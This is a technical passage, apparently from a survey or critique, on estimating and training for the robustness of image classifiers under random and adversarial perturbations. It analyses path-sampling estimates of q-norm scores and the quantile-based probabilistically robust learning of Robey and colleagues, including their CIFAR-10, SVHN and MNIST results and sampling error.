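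Here $L(\delta)$ is the loss under the perturbation $\delta$, and $z(t)$ is the normalizing constant of the distribution at $t$. At $t=0$ the distribution is ordinary noise and $z(0)=1$. As $t$ rises, perturbations with a high loss become more probable. At $t=q$ we have $z(q)=\mathbb E[L^q]$, so the score is $z(q)^{1/q}$.

Computing $z(q)$ directly is the original problem again. But its logarithm changes with $t$ in a simple way:

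$$\frac{d}{dt}\log z(t) = \frac{1}{z(t)}\int L(\delta)^t \log L(\delta)\,\mu(\delta)\,d\delta = \mathbb E_{\delta\sim p(\cdot\mid t)}\big[\log L(\delta)\big].$$

The derivative is just the average log loss of perturbations drawn from $p(\delta\mid t)$. Integrating from 0 to $q$, using $\log z(0)=0$, and dividing by $q$ gives

$$\log\|L\|_q = \frac1q\int_0^q \mathbb E_{\delta\sim p(\cdot\mid t)}\big[\log L(\delta)\big]\,dt .$$

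Rice and colleagues approximate the integral with $m$ evenly spaced values of $t$ and one sampled perturbation $\delta^{(i)}$ at each. They average the log losses and exponentiate, so the estimate is the geometric mean of the sampled losses:

$$\hat Z_{\text{path}} = \Big(\prod_{i=1}^m L(\delta^{(i)})\Big)^{1/m}.$$

No loss is raised to the power $q$ any more. The exponent now matters only through the choice of perturbations to sample.

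In the worked case, the average log loss at $t$ has the formula $3.072\,\big(\coth(0.001t) - 1/(0.001t)\big)$, so we can follow the method for $q=1000$ with just five values of $t$.

| t | Average log loss | Corresponding loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 250 | 0.25 | 1.29 |
| 500 | 0.50 | 1.65 |
| 750 | 0.74 | 2.10 |
| 1,000 | 0.96 | 2.62 |

The geometric mean of the five losses is 1.64, which agrees with the exact score to two decimals. Real samples would scatter around these averages with a standard deviation of only about 0.03 in the log. Five exact samples would therefore put the estimate within a few percent of the exact score, whereas five hundred random draws gave 1.10.

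The idea long predates its use on classifiers. Physicists call it thermodynamic integration, and Ogata proposed it in 1989 for integrals in as many as a thousand dimensions. Gelman and Meng (1998), in *Simulating Normalizing Constants*, generalized it and named it path sampling. They valued it partly because it averages logarithms, which are usually more stable than the ratios that other methods average. They also showed that the kind of path used here, which multiplies the starting density by a growing power of the loss, is generally not the most efficient.

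Their examples had between 17 and 70 dimensions, whereas a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072. Twenty years later, in *continuous tempering path sampling*, Gelman (2018) still expected an improved version to have problems in high or even moderate dimensions. The hard part is sampling from $p(\delta\mid t)$, which we know how to do exactly in the five-sample calculation.

### Sampling with a gradient

For a neural network, nobody can draw directly from $p(\delta\mid t)$. Rice and colleagues use Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which starts from some perturbation, proposes a move, and accepts or rejects it by a rule that makes the chain visit each region in proportion to its probability in the long run. The rule needs only the ratio of two densities, so the unknown $z(t)$ cancels. The whole procedure for one image is:

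1. Draw a starting perturbation at random and set $t=0$.
2. Make an MCMC move aimed at $p(\delta\mid t)$, starting from the last perturbation.
3. Record the log loss at the perturbation where the chain now stands.
4. Raise $t$ by $q/(m-1)$ and repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are $m$ records.
5. Average the records and exponentiate.

When the loss has a gradient with respect to the perturbation, the move in step 2 is Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC). It treats $\delta$ as the position of a puck sliding without friction over a landscape that is low where the density is high. The puck also has a momentum $r$, and its total energy is

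$$H(\delta,r) = -t\log L(\delta) - \log\mu(\delta) + \frac{\|r\|^2}{2\sigma^2},$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance from which each component of the momentum comes. (The formula in the paper has a plus sign before $\log\mu$. That slip is harmless for uniform noise, where $\log\mu$ is constant inside the neighborhood. With Gaussian noise it would drive the samples outwards.)

Each move begins with a fresh random momentum. The computer then follows the puck for a fixed number of leapfrog steps of size $\alpha$. Under uniform noise, one step consists of

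$$r \leftarrow r + \tfrac{\alpha t}{2}\nabla\log L(\delta),\qquad \delta \leftarrow \delta + \alpha r/\sigma^2,\qquad r \leftarrow r + \tfrac{\alpha t}{2}\nabla\log L(\delta).$$

At the end, the chain accepts the new position with probability $\min(1,e^{-\Delta H})$, where $\Delta H$ is the change in total energy, and otherwise stays where it was. A real puck would keep its energy constant, so the chain would accept every move. Rejections come from the error of simulating the motion in finite steps.

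Since $\nabla\log L = \nabla L/L$, the push on the puck has the same direction as the gradient that PGD follows. At $t=0$ there is no push, and the puck moves through the neighborhood in a straight line. At $t=1000$ the push towards higher loss is strong. HMC differs from an attack in its random momentum and acceptance rule, which together stop the chain from climbing to a peak and staying there when the peak has little probability under $p(\delta\mid t)$.

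The perturbed input must also stay inside the neighborhood. When a step carries a pixel's change past the limit $\epsilon$, the algorithm reflects the change back across the limit and flips the sign of that pixel's component of the momentum. With a limit of 0.03, for example, a change of 0.034 becomes $2(0.03)-0.034=0.026$. If the reflected value lies past the opposite limit, the algorithm reflects it again.

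HMC has stronger theoretical support than samplers that ignore the gradient. *A Conceptual Introduction to Hamiltonian Monte Carlo* (2017) cites preliminary results that guarantee fast convergence for a much wider class of distributions. Rice and colleagues acknowledge that HMC needs tuning. According to *Adaptive tuning of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo methods* (2025), small steps keep acceptance high but leave successive samples close together. Taking more steps per move makes the samples more independent but requires computing more gradients.

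Many neural networks use ReLU units, which output zero unless their input is positive, so the loss has a kink wherever a unit switches on or off. *Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on ReLU* (2024) shows that crossing such a kink usually causes an energy error proportional to the step size rather than its cube. Halving the step therefore halves the error, whereas on a smooth loss it would cut the error to an eighth. That analysis concerns chains that move through a network's weights, but the loss has similar kinks as a function of the pixels. If these errors caused frequent rejections, the chain would stay in place while $t$ rises.

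### Sampling without a gradient

Path sampling does not need a gradient. For rotations, flips and other spatial changes, Rice and colleagues replaced HMC with random-walk Metropolis, which adds a random step to the current perturbation $\delta$ and accepts the result $\delta'$ with probability $\min\big(1, p(\delta'\mid t)/p(\delta\mid t)\big)$. Under uniform noise, the ratio is $(L(\delta')/L(\delta))^t$ for proposals within the permitted range. The chain therefore accepts a step that lowers the loss by 10% about a third of the time at $t=10$, but only about once in 38,000 attempts at $t=100$.

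Poppelaars and van Daalen (2026) explain in *Choosing the right MCMC sampler* that narrow steps explore slowly, while wide steps mostly land in regions of low probability, so the chain rejects them. With many dimensions, no step width works well. Spatial changes have only five parameters, so the method is much more reasonable for them than it would be for 3,072 pixels.

Rice and colleagues flipped the image with probability one half and drew the other steps from normal distributions, with a spread of 5 degrees for rotation, 2 pixels for cropping and 0.5 for the scale factor. The spread for scale is surprisingly large. The permitted scales run only from 0.9 to 1.1, so most steps leave the neighborhood unless the code treats them specially. A different sampler might also work better on problems of this size. On test landscapes with three, five and eight dimensions, Poppelaars and van Daalen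 got the best results from differential evolution, which runs many chains together and builds each step from the difference between two of them.

### What an estimate costs

On CIFAR-10, Rice and colleagues took 50 samples per image with 10 leapfrog steps each, which requires 500 gradient computations per image for one value of $q$, or 5 million for all 10,000 test images. On MNIST, they took 100 samples per image with 20 steps each, which requires 2,000 gradient computations per image.

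They gave the Monte Carlo estimate the same number of iterations as path sampling, 500 draws on CIFAR-10 and 2,000 on MNIST. This favors path sampling, because a random draw needs only the loss, and computing the gradient as well takes roughly three times as long. But Monte Carlo would still do poorly at large $q$ with three times as many draws. The PGD attack on CIFAR-10, with 50 steps and 10 restarts, also used 500 gradients per image, so computing a score at one value of $q$ took about as much computation as the attack.

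### How the two estimates compare

At $q=1$ the two estimators agree to three decimals on all six networks. At larger $q$ they separate, as the table shows.

| Data set and training | Random draws, q = 10 | Random draws, q = 100 | Random draws, q = 1,000 | Path sampling, q = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard | 0.787 | 1.153 | 1.216 | 2.718 |
| CIFAR-10, noise-trained | 0.532 | 0.717 | 0.756 | 1.490 |
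| CIFAR-10, adversarially trained | 0.734 | 0.743 | 0.761 | 0.743 |
| MNIST, standard | 0.140 | 0.251 | 0.268 | 1.420 |
| MNIST, noise-trained | 0.084 | 0.143 | 0.154 | 0.692 |
| MNIST, adversarially trained | 0.051 | 0.076 | 0.081 | 0.101 |

With random draws, the noise-trained CIFAR-10 network still ranks first at $q=100$, with 0.717 against 0.743 for the adversarially trained one. Path sampling reverses that order because it doubles the estimate for the noise-trained network and leaves the other at 0.743. Even at $q=1000$, the noise-trained network is slightly ahead with random draws, at 0.756 against 0.761. Someone using only random draws would conclude that noise training beats adversarial training on CIFAR-10 at every tested $q$.

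On MNIST, both estimators rank the adversarially trained network first from $q=10$ upwards, so the choice of estimator affects only the size of the gaps between networks, but it affects them a lot. For the standard network at $q=1000$, random draws give 0.268 and path sampling gives 4.456.

The pattern fits the bias of Monte Carlo. The Monte Carlo estimates stop rising between $q=100$ and $q=1000$ because at both values they are already close to the largest loss among the draws. The bias is smallest for the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, since its loss varies so little across the neighborhood that almost any sample is representative.

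Rice and colleagues also plotted both estimates as the number of iterations grew to 5,000, for the standard CIFAR-10 network on a single batch of images. At $q=1$ the two estimates settled on the same value after a similar number of iterations. At $q=100$ they quickly diverged, with path sampling much higher. Too few draws therefore can't explain the gap, at least up to ten times the number used for the table. But path sampling may still not have reached the right value, because its curve would also level off if the chain were stuck in one part of the neighborhood.

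The gap between the two estimators was smaller in the spatial test. Random draws gave 0.450, 2.268, 3.687 and 3.865 for the standard network at $q=1$, 10, 100 and 1,000, and 0.191, 0.800, 1.246 and 1.300 for the network trained on random transformations. The path-sampled scores are slightly lower at $q=1$ and higher at the other three values. At $q=1000$ they are 26% higher for the standard network and 32% higher for the other. Both estimators rank the network trained on random transformations first at every $q$. These figures are averages of three runs with different random seeds.

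But path sampling used about 20 times as much computation in this comparison. Both methods used 500 samples, and path sampling made 20 Metropolis steps for each sample it kept, so it computed the loss about 10,000 times per image, compared with 500 for the other method. With five parameters, the extra random draws could find noticeably higher losses, so they probably explain part of the gap at $q=100$ and $q=1000$.

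The "adversarial loss" in this test is the largest loss that the Metropolis chain encountered on each image, averaged over images. A geometric mean can't exceed the largest number in it, so the path estimate could not have exceeded this figure, and both would miss any high-loss region that the chain never entered. A grid would be a useful check. Steps of one degree in rotation and 1% in scale, with both flips and crops of 0 to 4 pixels in each direction, make 22,050 combinations, about twice the number of losses that the chain computed. Averaging over the grid would give a nearly exact score for moderate $q$, and the largest loss on the grid would be a maximum that does not depend on the chain.

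### Is a higher estimate a better one?

Rice and colleagues treat the higher of two estimates as the more accurate. This is nearly right for Monte Carlo when $q$ is large, because an overestimate is then very unlikely, but it isn't right for every method. If we replaced the sampler with PGD and took the geometric mean of the losses it found, the standard CIFAR-10 network would score about 18 at every $q$, including $q=1$, where its true score is about 0.45.

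Even with a perfect sampler, path sampling can overestimate the score on average. If we draw each $t$ at random between 0 and $q$, as in one version of Gelman and Meng's method, the average log loss is an unbiased estimate of the log of the score. Exponentiating it biases the estimate of the score upward, because the exponential is convex. If the error in the log is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.3, the estimate is on average 4.6% too high.

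Rice and colleagues use evenly spaced values of $t$ instead, and this allows a much stronger statement by way of a related method. Neal (1998), in *Annealed Importance Sampling*, moved a chain through a similar sequence of distributions and gave each run a weight that corrects for the chain's failure to keep up. In the notation of Grosse, Ghahramani and Adams (2015), in *Sandwiching the marginal likelihood using bidirectional Monte Carlo*, the weight gains a factor at each stage, the ratio of the next unnormalized density to the current one at the chain's present position. Here the ratio is $L(\delta^{(i)})^{q/(m-1)}$, since $t$ rises by $q/(m-1)$ each time. Multiplying the $m-1$ factors gives

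$$w = \prod_{i=1}^{m-1} L(\delta^{(i)})^{q/(m-1)} = G^q,$$

where $G$ is the geometric mean of the first $m-1$ sampled losses. So $G$ is the estimate of Rice and colleagues without its last sample.

The expected weight is exactly $\mathbb E[L^q]$, even if the chain's distribution is far from $p(\delta\mid t)$, as long as the first perturbation is a true random draw and each move leaves $p(\delta\mid t)$ invariant. The two Monte Carlo inequalities therefore also apply to $G$. Its expected value is at most the true score, and the probability that it exceeds the true score by a factor of $a$ is at most $a^{-q}$.

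Only the last sample can break this, and if its loss is twice the geometric mean of the other 49, it raises the estimate by just 1.4%. The premise therefore holds to within a few percent for a correctly built sampler at $q=100$ and above. For the standard CIFAR-10 network, the gap between 1.153 and 2.718 is far too large to be such an overestimate, so the remaining explanation is that Monte Carlo underestimates the q-norm.

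Errors in the other direction can be large. If the chain never moved, the estimate would be the loss at its random starting point. With 50 samples and $q=1000$, $t$ jumps by about 20 between samples, and the pixel experiments made one move of ten leapfrog steps at each value of $t$. If the region of high loss is far away, the chain may still be where the loss is low when $t$ is already high.

Losses near zero can also distort the estimate, because their logarithms are large negative numbers. Suppose the first random draw has a loss of $10^{-6}$, which is common for a confident network, and the other 49 samples all have a loss of 5. The geometric mean is then 3.67, so that one draw has lowered the estimate by 27%, although it represents a range of $t$ that may matter very little at $q=1000$. The trapezoidal rule, which Gelman and Meng recommend for a fixed grid of $t$, gives the two end samples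 half weight and yields 4.27. Placing more values of $t$ near zero would help further.

If the computer rounds a single loss to exactly zero, the whole estimate becomes zero. Adding 0.001 to every loss avoids this and raises the true q-norm by at most 0.001. Path sampling fails for the 0-1 loss in its original form. For any $t$ above zero, the sampler should visit only misclassified perturbations, where the log of the loss is zero, so the estimate is 1 if the first draw is misclassified and 0 if it is not, whatever the true score $p^{1/q}$ is.

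In some of the published results, path sampling underestimates the q-norm. For the adversarially trained MNIST network at $q=10$, path sampling gives 0.048 and random draws give 0.051. Since random draws also underestimate the q-norm on average, the path estimate is probably at least 6% too low. Path sampling also gives a lower estimate than random draws at $q=10$ for two of the MNIST networks trained on path-sampled q-norms, and in the spatial test at $q=1$, where random draws are unbiased.

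A tester could reduce this error by following Neal and running several independent chains per image, averaging their weights $G^q$, and taking the $q$-th root. The result converges to the true score as the number of chains grows. At large $q$ it is close to the largest $G$ among the chains, so the higher estimate is the better one.

### Bracketing the true value

Running more forward chains still gives only a lower estimate. Grosse and colleagues obtain an upper estimate by running the chain backwards, starting with an exact sample from the final distribution, $p(\delta\mid q)$, and moving down through smaller values of $t$. The estimate is the geometric mean of all the losses except the one at $t=0$, and the probability that it falls below the true score by a factor $a$ is at most $a^{-q}$. If the forward and backward estimates nearly agree, the true score almost certainly lies close to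 both.

In the worked case with $q=1000$ and 50 samples, exact sampling would give about 1.63 forwards and 1.66 backwards, compared with the true value of 1.64. On average, the logs of the two estimates differ by the average log loss at $t=q$ minus that at $t=0$, divided by $m-1$. If an image's loss ranged from $10^{-6}$ to 5, the upper estimate would therefore be about 37% above the lower one, and the image would need more samples.

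The difficulty is getting the exact sample that the backward chain starts from. Grosse and colleagues get theirs by simulating data from a statistical model, so they already know the hidden values behind the data. They knew of no way to get accurate upper bounds for real data. Their method of getting an exact sample isn't available for a trained image classifier. Starting the backward chain from the end of a forward chain doesn't solve the problem, because if the forward chain missed the worst region, the backward estimate would be too low as well. No published work appears to have bracketed the q-norm of a classifier's loss in this way.

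A tester could still use the method to check the sampler. With the artificial loss $e^{w\cdot\delta}$, the changes to different pixels stay independent at every $t$, so exact samples are easy to draw even in 3,072 dimensions. Running HMC on this loss with the step sizes meant for a real network would show whether it tracks the distribution as $t$ rises. However, a smooth artificial loss is easier to sample from than a network's.

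The largest loss in the neighborhood is a cruder upper bound on the q-norm, but it is enough for the disputed CIFAR-10 ranking at $q=100$. For the adversarially trained network, PGD finds a largest loss of 1.411 on average. Path sampling estimates the noise-trained network's q-norm at 1.490, which is more likely too low than too high. If PGD came close to the true maximum, the adversarially trained network ranks first however badly the chain sampled its neighborhoods. The margin is only about 5%, so a stronger attack could invalidate this argument, though that alone would not restore the Monte Carlo order.

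## Quantile scores and probabilistically robust learning

A q-norm counts every perturbation and gives more weight to the worst. At ICML in 2022, Robey and colleagues proposed ignoring the worst fraction $\rho$ of perturbations around each input, where the tester chooses $\rho$, and requiring the classifier to do well on the rest. They called training with this aim probabilistically robust learning. Their motive was that adversarial training lowers accuracy on ordinary images, and a few very rare perturbations may cause most of that drop. Planners in operations research have similarly allowed constraints to fail with a small probability since the 1950s.

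The training objective is the mean of the quantile score $Q_\rho(L)$ over inputs. For testing, Robey and colleagues use the 0-1 loss, which turns the score into a pass or fail for each input. Quantile accuracy is the fraction of inputs that pass:

$$\mathrm{ProbAcc}(\rho) = \mathbb P_{(x,y)}\Big[\,\mathbb P_{\delta\sim\mu}\big(h(x+\delta)=y\big) \ge 1-\rho\,\Big].$$

Suppose a classifier is wrong on 0%, 0.4%, 3% and 60% of the perturbations around four test inputs. Its quantile accuracy is 50% at $\rho=0.01$ and 75% at $\rho=0.05$, while its average accuracy under noise is 84%. (An input can pass even if the classifier gets the unperturbed image wrong.)

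### The case against q and t

Robey and colleagues want a score that spans the range from average to worst case, has an interpretable parameter, and is practical to train on. They agree that the q-norm and the tilted loss span the range, but object that nobody can tell how much robustness a given $q$ or $t$ will produce. They also object that the q-norm takes too much computation to use in training, and that the gradient of the tilted loss becomes unstable at large $t$.

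The objection about meaning is partly right. "Correct on 99% of perturbations" needs no explanation, and $q=100$ does. But $q$ is not meaningless, because Markov's inequality turns a q-norm into a bound on every quantile:

$$Q_\rho(L) \le \rho^{-1/q}\,\|L\|_q .$$

At $q=100$ and $\rho=0.01$, the factor multiplying the q-norm is 1.05, so the loss on 99% of perturbations is at most 5% above the q-norm. Even at $\rho=10^{-9}$ the factor is only 1.23. A low q-norm at $q=100$ therefore guarantees a low quantile score at any tail share a tester is likely to choose. A low quantile score does not guarantee a low q-norm, because losses above the quantile can be arbitrarily large.

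The earlier results on both losses showed that the objections about training are well founded, but the quantile is no easier to train on. Robey and colleagues describe it as non-convex and non-smooth, and their algorithm instead minimizes CVaR, an upper bound on the quantile.

With this substitution, $\rho$ also loses much of its meaning in training, though in the test it is still the share of perturbations that may be misclassified. For their main results, they chose the training value of $\rho$ by cross-validation from eight candidates between 0.01 and 4.0, even though a share can't exceed 1. They were surprised to find that larger training values tended to give higher quantile accuracy, and suspected that training was unstable at small ones. So a user who wants 99% of perturbations classified correctly can't simply train at $\rho=0.01$, but has to search for a good value, as with $q$ or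 $t$.

### Why one half does not give the average

The quantile score at $\rho=1/2$ is the median of the loss, which can differ from the average loss even when the noise is symmetric, because symmetric noise can produce a very skewed loss. Robey and colleagues say the two are equal for symmetric noise such as uniform or Gaussian, because the mean and median of such noise coincide.

The loss $e^{w\cdot\delta}$ from the earlier worked case shows this. Uniform noise makes $w\cdot\delta$ symmetric around zero, so the median loss is exactly 1, while the mean is 1.05 for the classifier that depends on 32 pixel values. The gap is wider with the 0-1 loss. An input that the classifier gets wrong on 30% of perturbations has a median loss of 0 and a mean loss of 0.3. The remark does hold if the loss is linear in the perturbation, but neither cross-entropy nor the 0-1 loss is linear.

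For a linear classifier under the 0-1 loss, $\rho=1/2$ gives the error on unperturbed inputs, because a flat boundary can put more than half of a ball on the wrong side only if the center is also on the wrong side. As $\rho$ rises further towards 1, the quantile score falls towards the smallest loss in the neighborhood. It usually crosses the mean, but at a different $\rho$ for each input. Robey and colleagues reasonably say that the upper end matters little because they care about $\rho$ near zero, but only the worst-case end of the range is exact.

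### What ignoring 1% of a ball leaves

Proposition 4.1 in the paper concerns a linear classifier for two classes. Each class has a Gaussian distribution in $d$ dimensions with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, one centered at $\mu$ and the other at $-\mu$. The perturbations are uniform over a ball of radius $\epsilon$, with $\epsilon$ smaller than the length of $\mu$.

A linear classifier has a flat boundary, so if the boundary cuts the ball around an input, it slices off a cap. The input passes if the cap on the wrong side contains at most a share $\rho$ of the ball. This happens exactly when the input is on the right side and at least a certain distance $v_\rho$ from the boundary. Passing the quantile test on a ball of radius $\epsilon$ is therefore the same as withstanding every perturbation in a smaller ball of radius $v_\rho$. In high dimensions,

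$$v_\rho \approx \frac{\epsilon\,\Phi^{-1}(1-\rho)}{\sqrt d},$$

where $\Phi^{-1}(1-\rho)$ is the number of standard deviations that a normal variable exceeds with probability $\rho$.

For CIFAR-10 images, $d$ is 3,072 and $\sqrt d$ is 55.4. At $\rho=0.01$ the normal value is 2.33, so $v_\rho$ is $0.042\epsilon$. At $\rho=10^{-9}$ the normal value is 6.0, and $v_\rho$ is still only $0.11\epsilon$. The last column below gives the lowest error a linear classifier can reach when the classes are equally common, $\mu$ has length 2 and $\epsilon=1$.

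| Tail share ρ | Effective radius | Lowest error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 2.3% |
| 0.01 | 0.042ε | 2.5% |
| 10⁻⁹ | 0.11ε | 2.9% |
| 10⁻²⁰ | 0.17ε | 3.3% |
| 0 | ε | 15.9% |

The proposition generalizes this pattern. The gap between the best quantile error and the best ordinary error shrinks like $1/\sqrt d$ for any fixed $\rho$ above zero, but stays constant at $\rho=0$. Robey and colleagues prove the same rates for a linear regression problem. They conclude that in high dimensions, requiring robustness to nearly all perturbations adds almost no error, whereas requiring robustness to all of them adds a lot.

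The arithmetic is right, but the increase in error vanishes because the size of the changes the classifier must withstand also vanishes. A classifier that withstands changes of size $0.042\epsilon$ offers little protection from someone who can make changes of size $\epsilon$. When the two classes are equally common, the best linear classifier assigns each input to the nearer center, whatever the value of $\rho$. The 2.3% and the 15.9% are scores of this one classifier under two tests, so worst-case robustness does not reduce ordinary accuracy in this example. With unequal classes, the best boundary moves towards the rarer class as $\rho$ falls, which reduces ordinary accuracy.

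A value of $\rho$ chosen for one data set may not suit another, which was also a weakness of $q$. By the formula, ignoring 1% of the ball reduces the radius to $0.083\epsilon$ for MNIST digits and to $0.006\epsilon$ for a color image of 224 by 224 pixels.

The paper's experiments limit the change to each pixel value separately, so the neighborhood is a cube, and its effective size depends on the classifier. Take a linear classifier that weights all 3,072 pixel values equally. At $\rho=0.01$, it passes the quantile test if it withstands only 2.4% of the permitted change. The figure is 24% if it uses 32 pixel values and 98% if it uses one. With the usual CIFAR-10 limit of 8 brightness levels, 2.4% is a change of 0.19 levels.

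### Which classifiers are easier to learn

Proposition 4.2 compares how many training examples worst-case, quantile and ordinary learning need before scores on the training set reliably match scores on new data. That number grows with the VC dimension of the problem, the largest number of examples on which the candidate classifiers can produce every possible pattern of right and wrong. It can be far larger for worst-case scores than for ordinary ones. According to the proposition, for any threshold $\rho_0$ below one half, there is a set of candidates for which worst-case learning needs on the order of $\log_2(1/\rho_0)$ examples, while quantile learning at any $\rho$ between $\rho_0$ and $1-\rho_0$ needs only a constant number, as ordinary learning does.

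The proof constructs candidate classifiers that each output the label 1 everywhere except in their own set of small regions, which fill at most a share $\rho_0$ of any neighborhood. Every region affects the worst-case score, so the candidates produce many different patterns of right and wrong. The regions don't affect the quantile score, so all candidates get the same score on any given input, and learning is easy because every candidate is equally good. The difference is also modest at practical tail shares. For $\rho_0=0.01$, the construction gives a VC dimension of at least 8 for the worst case and 1 for the quantile.

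This existence result doesn't show that quantile learning is easier in general, and Raman and colleagues proved that in some cases it is not. They changed the construction by adding to each neighborhood a region of share exactly $\rho$ that every candidate gets wrong. Any further pocket of errors, however small, then pushes the share of errors above $\rho$ and raises the quantile loss, just as it would raise the maximum loss without the added region. For every $\rho$, they found a set of candidates with VC dimension at most 1 for which no rule that picks from the set can guarantee a nearly optimal choice, however many examples it gets.

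The difficulty arises because the loss jumps from 0 to 1 when the share of errors passes $\rho$. The positive theorem of Raman and colleagues described earlier does not cover losses with such jumps, but it covers the share of errors divided by $\rho$ and capped at 1. Learning also becomes possible if one tests the learned classifier at $\rho$ but compares it with the best candidate at a smaller tail share $\rho^*$. The required number of examples then grows roughly as $1/(\rho-\rho^*)^2$, so a narrow gap requires many examples.

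### Results on CIFAR-10

Robey and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a common mid-sized image network, on CIFAR-10 with each of ten methods and tested the resulting networks under uniform noise of up to 8/255 per pixel value. One baseline is DALE, an adversarial training method that several of them had published the year before. According to *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, DALE finds its perturbations by gradient steps with added noise and keeps the loss on clean images below a set limit. The table shows results for seven of the ten methods, in percent.

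| Training | Clean | Random noise | PGD | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.05 | ρ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.38 | 91.31 | 1.25 | 86.35 | 84.20 | 79.17 |
| Noise | 94.21 | 91.15 | 1.08 | 86.35 | 84.15 | 79.19 |
| Tilted loss | 93.19 | 89.95 | 8.93 | 84.42 | 82.11 | 76.46 |
| q-norm | 85.07 | 84.41 | 3.24 | 79.50 | 77.96 | 74.76 |
| PGD | 84.38 | 84.15 | 47.07 | 83.18 | 82.90 | 82.32 |
| DALE | 84.83 | 84.69 | 50.02 | 83.77 | 83.53 | 82.90 |
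| Proposed method | 93.82 | 93.77 | 0.71 | 91.45 | 90.63 | 88.55 |

The proposed method has the highest quantile accuracy at all three tail shares and loses only half a point of clean accuracy. At $\rho=0.01$ it scores 88.55%, which is 5.65 points above DALE, although the paper's text gives the lead as more than six points over every baseline.

Under PGD, the order is nearly reversed. The proposed method classifies 0.71% of attacked images correctly, the lowest of the ten methods, while DALE classifies 50.02% correctly. The effective-radius calculation makes this less surprising, because a network can pass at $\rho=0.01$ while withstanding only a small fraction of the change that PGD may use. The survey *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (Zhao, 2025) likewise finds that training on quantile-type objectives has improved adversarial robustness only a little.

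Whether standard training or DALE has higher accuracy depends on the tail share $\rho$. Standard training is ahead at $\rho=0.1$ and slightly ahead at 0.05 (84.20% against 83.53%), but behind at 0.01 (79.17% against 82.90%). DALE misclassifies about 15% of clean images, but its correct predictions stay correct under almost all noise. Its accuracy falls by less than a percentage point between $\rho=0.1$ and $\rho=0.01$, while standard training's falls by seven.

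The noise-trained network scores 91.15% on random noise, slightly below the standard network's 91.31%. This is puzzling because training on noise should help, as it did for the mean loss in Rice and colleagues' experiments. The proposed method also trains on random perturbations, with 20 draws per image, and reaches 93.77%. Some of its advantage may therefore come from the number of draws or other training details, which the table can't separate from the choice of objective. A noise-trained baseline with 20 draws per image would help.

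The q-norm network has the lowest quantile accuracy of the seven, although Rice and colleagues had already reported that q-norm training was difficult on CIFAR-10. The criticism of $q$ as a training objective looks justified here. The tilted loss also scores below standard training in every column except PGD, where it beats both standard training and the proposed method.

### SVHN and MNIST

The results are closer together on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers. At $\rho=0.01$ the proposed method scores 91.74%, noise training 89.92%, standard training 89.42% and DALE 89.19%. Unlike on CIFAR-10, adversarial training with DALE does no better than standard training at this tail share. Under PGD, DALE scores 51.98% and the proposed method 3.11%.

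In the SVHN table, the PGD-trained network falls from 89.68% at $\rho=0.05$ to 83.82% at $\rho=0.01$, after losing only half a point between 0.1 and 0.05. The next row, for a different adversarially trained network, has the same 83.82%, so one of the two figures may be a copying error.

On MNIST, all four methods score highly at $\rho=0.01$: 98.54% for the proposed method, 98.34% for PGD training, 98.23% for q-norm training and 96.66% for standard training. The proposed method's lead of 0.2 points over PGD training amounts to 20 of the 10,000 test digits. Under attack, however, PGD training scores 94.45% and the proposed method 26.03%. On these numbers, the proposed method is preferable only if one is very confident that nobody will attack the classifier.

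Robey and colleagues also write that their method consistently beats the q-norm and the tilted loss on clean, noisy and quantile accuracy. On MNIST, however, the q-norm network matches its 99.25% accuracy on noisy digits and is 0.01 percentage points more accurate on clean ones.

### What 100 draws can decide

To estimate quantile accuracy, the tester draws $n$ perturbations per input and counts the errors. The input passes if there are at most $\rho n$ errors. The paper's appendix gives $n=100$ under the heading for MNIST and no separate number for CIFAR-10 or SVHN, so all three probably use 100.

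With 100 draws and $\rho=0.01$, an input passes if it has no more than one error. An input that fails on 2% of perturbations should not pass, but its chance of doing so is

$$0.98^{100} + 100(0.02)(0.98)^{99} = 0.133+0.271 = 0.40.$$

The table gives the chance of passing for other inputs, and what happens with 1,000 draws.

| True share of errors | Correct result | 100 draws | 1,000 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
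| 0.5% | pass | 91% | 99% |
| 1% | pass | 74% | 58% |
| 2% | fail | 40% | 1% |
| 3% | fail | 19% | under 0.1% |
| 5% | fail | 4% | under 0.1% |

With 100 draws, the test makes mistakes in both directions but is too lenient overall. An input whose true share of errors is about 1.7% has an even chance of passing. The expected result is the true quantile accuracy averaged over tail shares that have the same distribution as the second-smallest of 100 random numbers between 0 and 1, with a mean of 2%.

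This allows a rough correction of the published CIFAR-10 figures. If quantile accuracy is linear in $\log\rho$ between the last two columns, the figure at $\rho=0.01$ is too high by about 1.6 points for standard training, 0.7 for the proposed method and 0.2 for DALE. After correction, the methods keep their order at $\rho=0.01$, and the proposed method's lead over DALE shrinks to about 5.2 points. At $\rho=0.05$, standard training's lead over DALE shrinks from 0.67 points to about 0.4, or 40 test images. The paper doesn't report how much results vary between training runs, and a second run might well reverse a lead of that size.

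The two leading curves, for the proposed method and DALE, must also cross, since DALE does far better in the worst case. If both kept falling at the corrected rates, DALE would overtake the proposed method near $\rho=10^{-4}$. This estimate extrapolates far from only two points per curve, and 100 draws are too few to test it.

A stricter tester can require statistical confidence before an input passes. *Double Down on Defense* (2026) does this for programs that recognize altered copies of an image, by drawing random noise and computing a Clopper–Pearson bound, an exact confidence limit for a proportion. For quantile accuracy, an input would pass only if the upper limit on its share of errors were at most $\rho$. With no errors in 100 draws, the 95% upper limit is 2.95%, so no input could pass at $\rho=0.01$ with that many draws. Passing at this $\rho$ takes at least 299 draws, and with exactly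 299, all must be correct.

### Shares too small to sample

Plain random sampling remains practical for error shares well below 1%. *SCARCE* (2026) uses a million draws per MNIST image as the ground truth for a faster estimator, and a million draws measure an error share of $10^{-4}$ to within about 10% of its value. At an error share of $10^{-9}$, even a billion draws would produce only one error on average.

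Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, estimated such shares with adaptive multilevel splitting, which breaks one rare event into a chain of fairly common ones. For each perturbed input they compute a margin, the highest output for any other label minus the output for the original label. The prediction changes when the margin reaches zero. The procedure is:

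1. Draw 10,000 random perturbations and compute their margins.
2. Set a level that the top tenth of the margins reach.
3. Discard the perturbations below the level and copy the survivors until there are 10,000 again.
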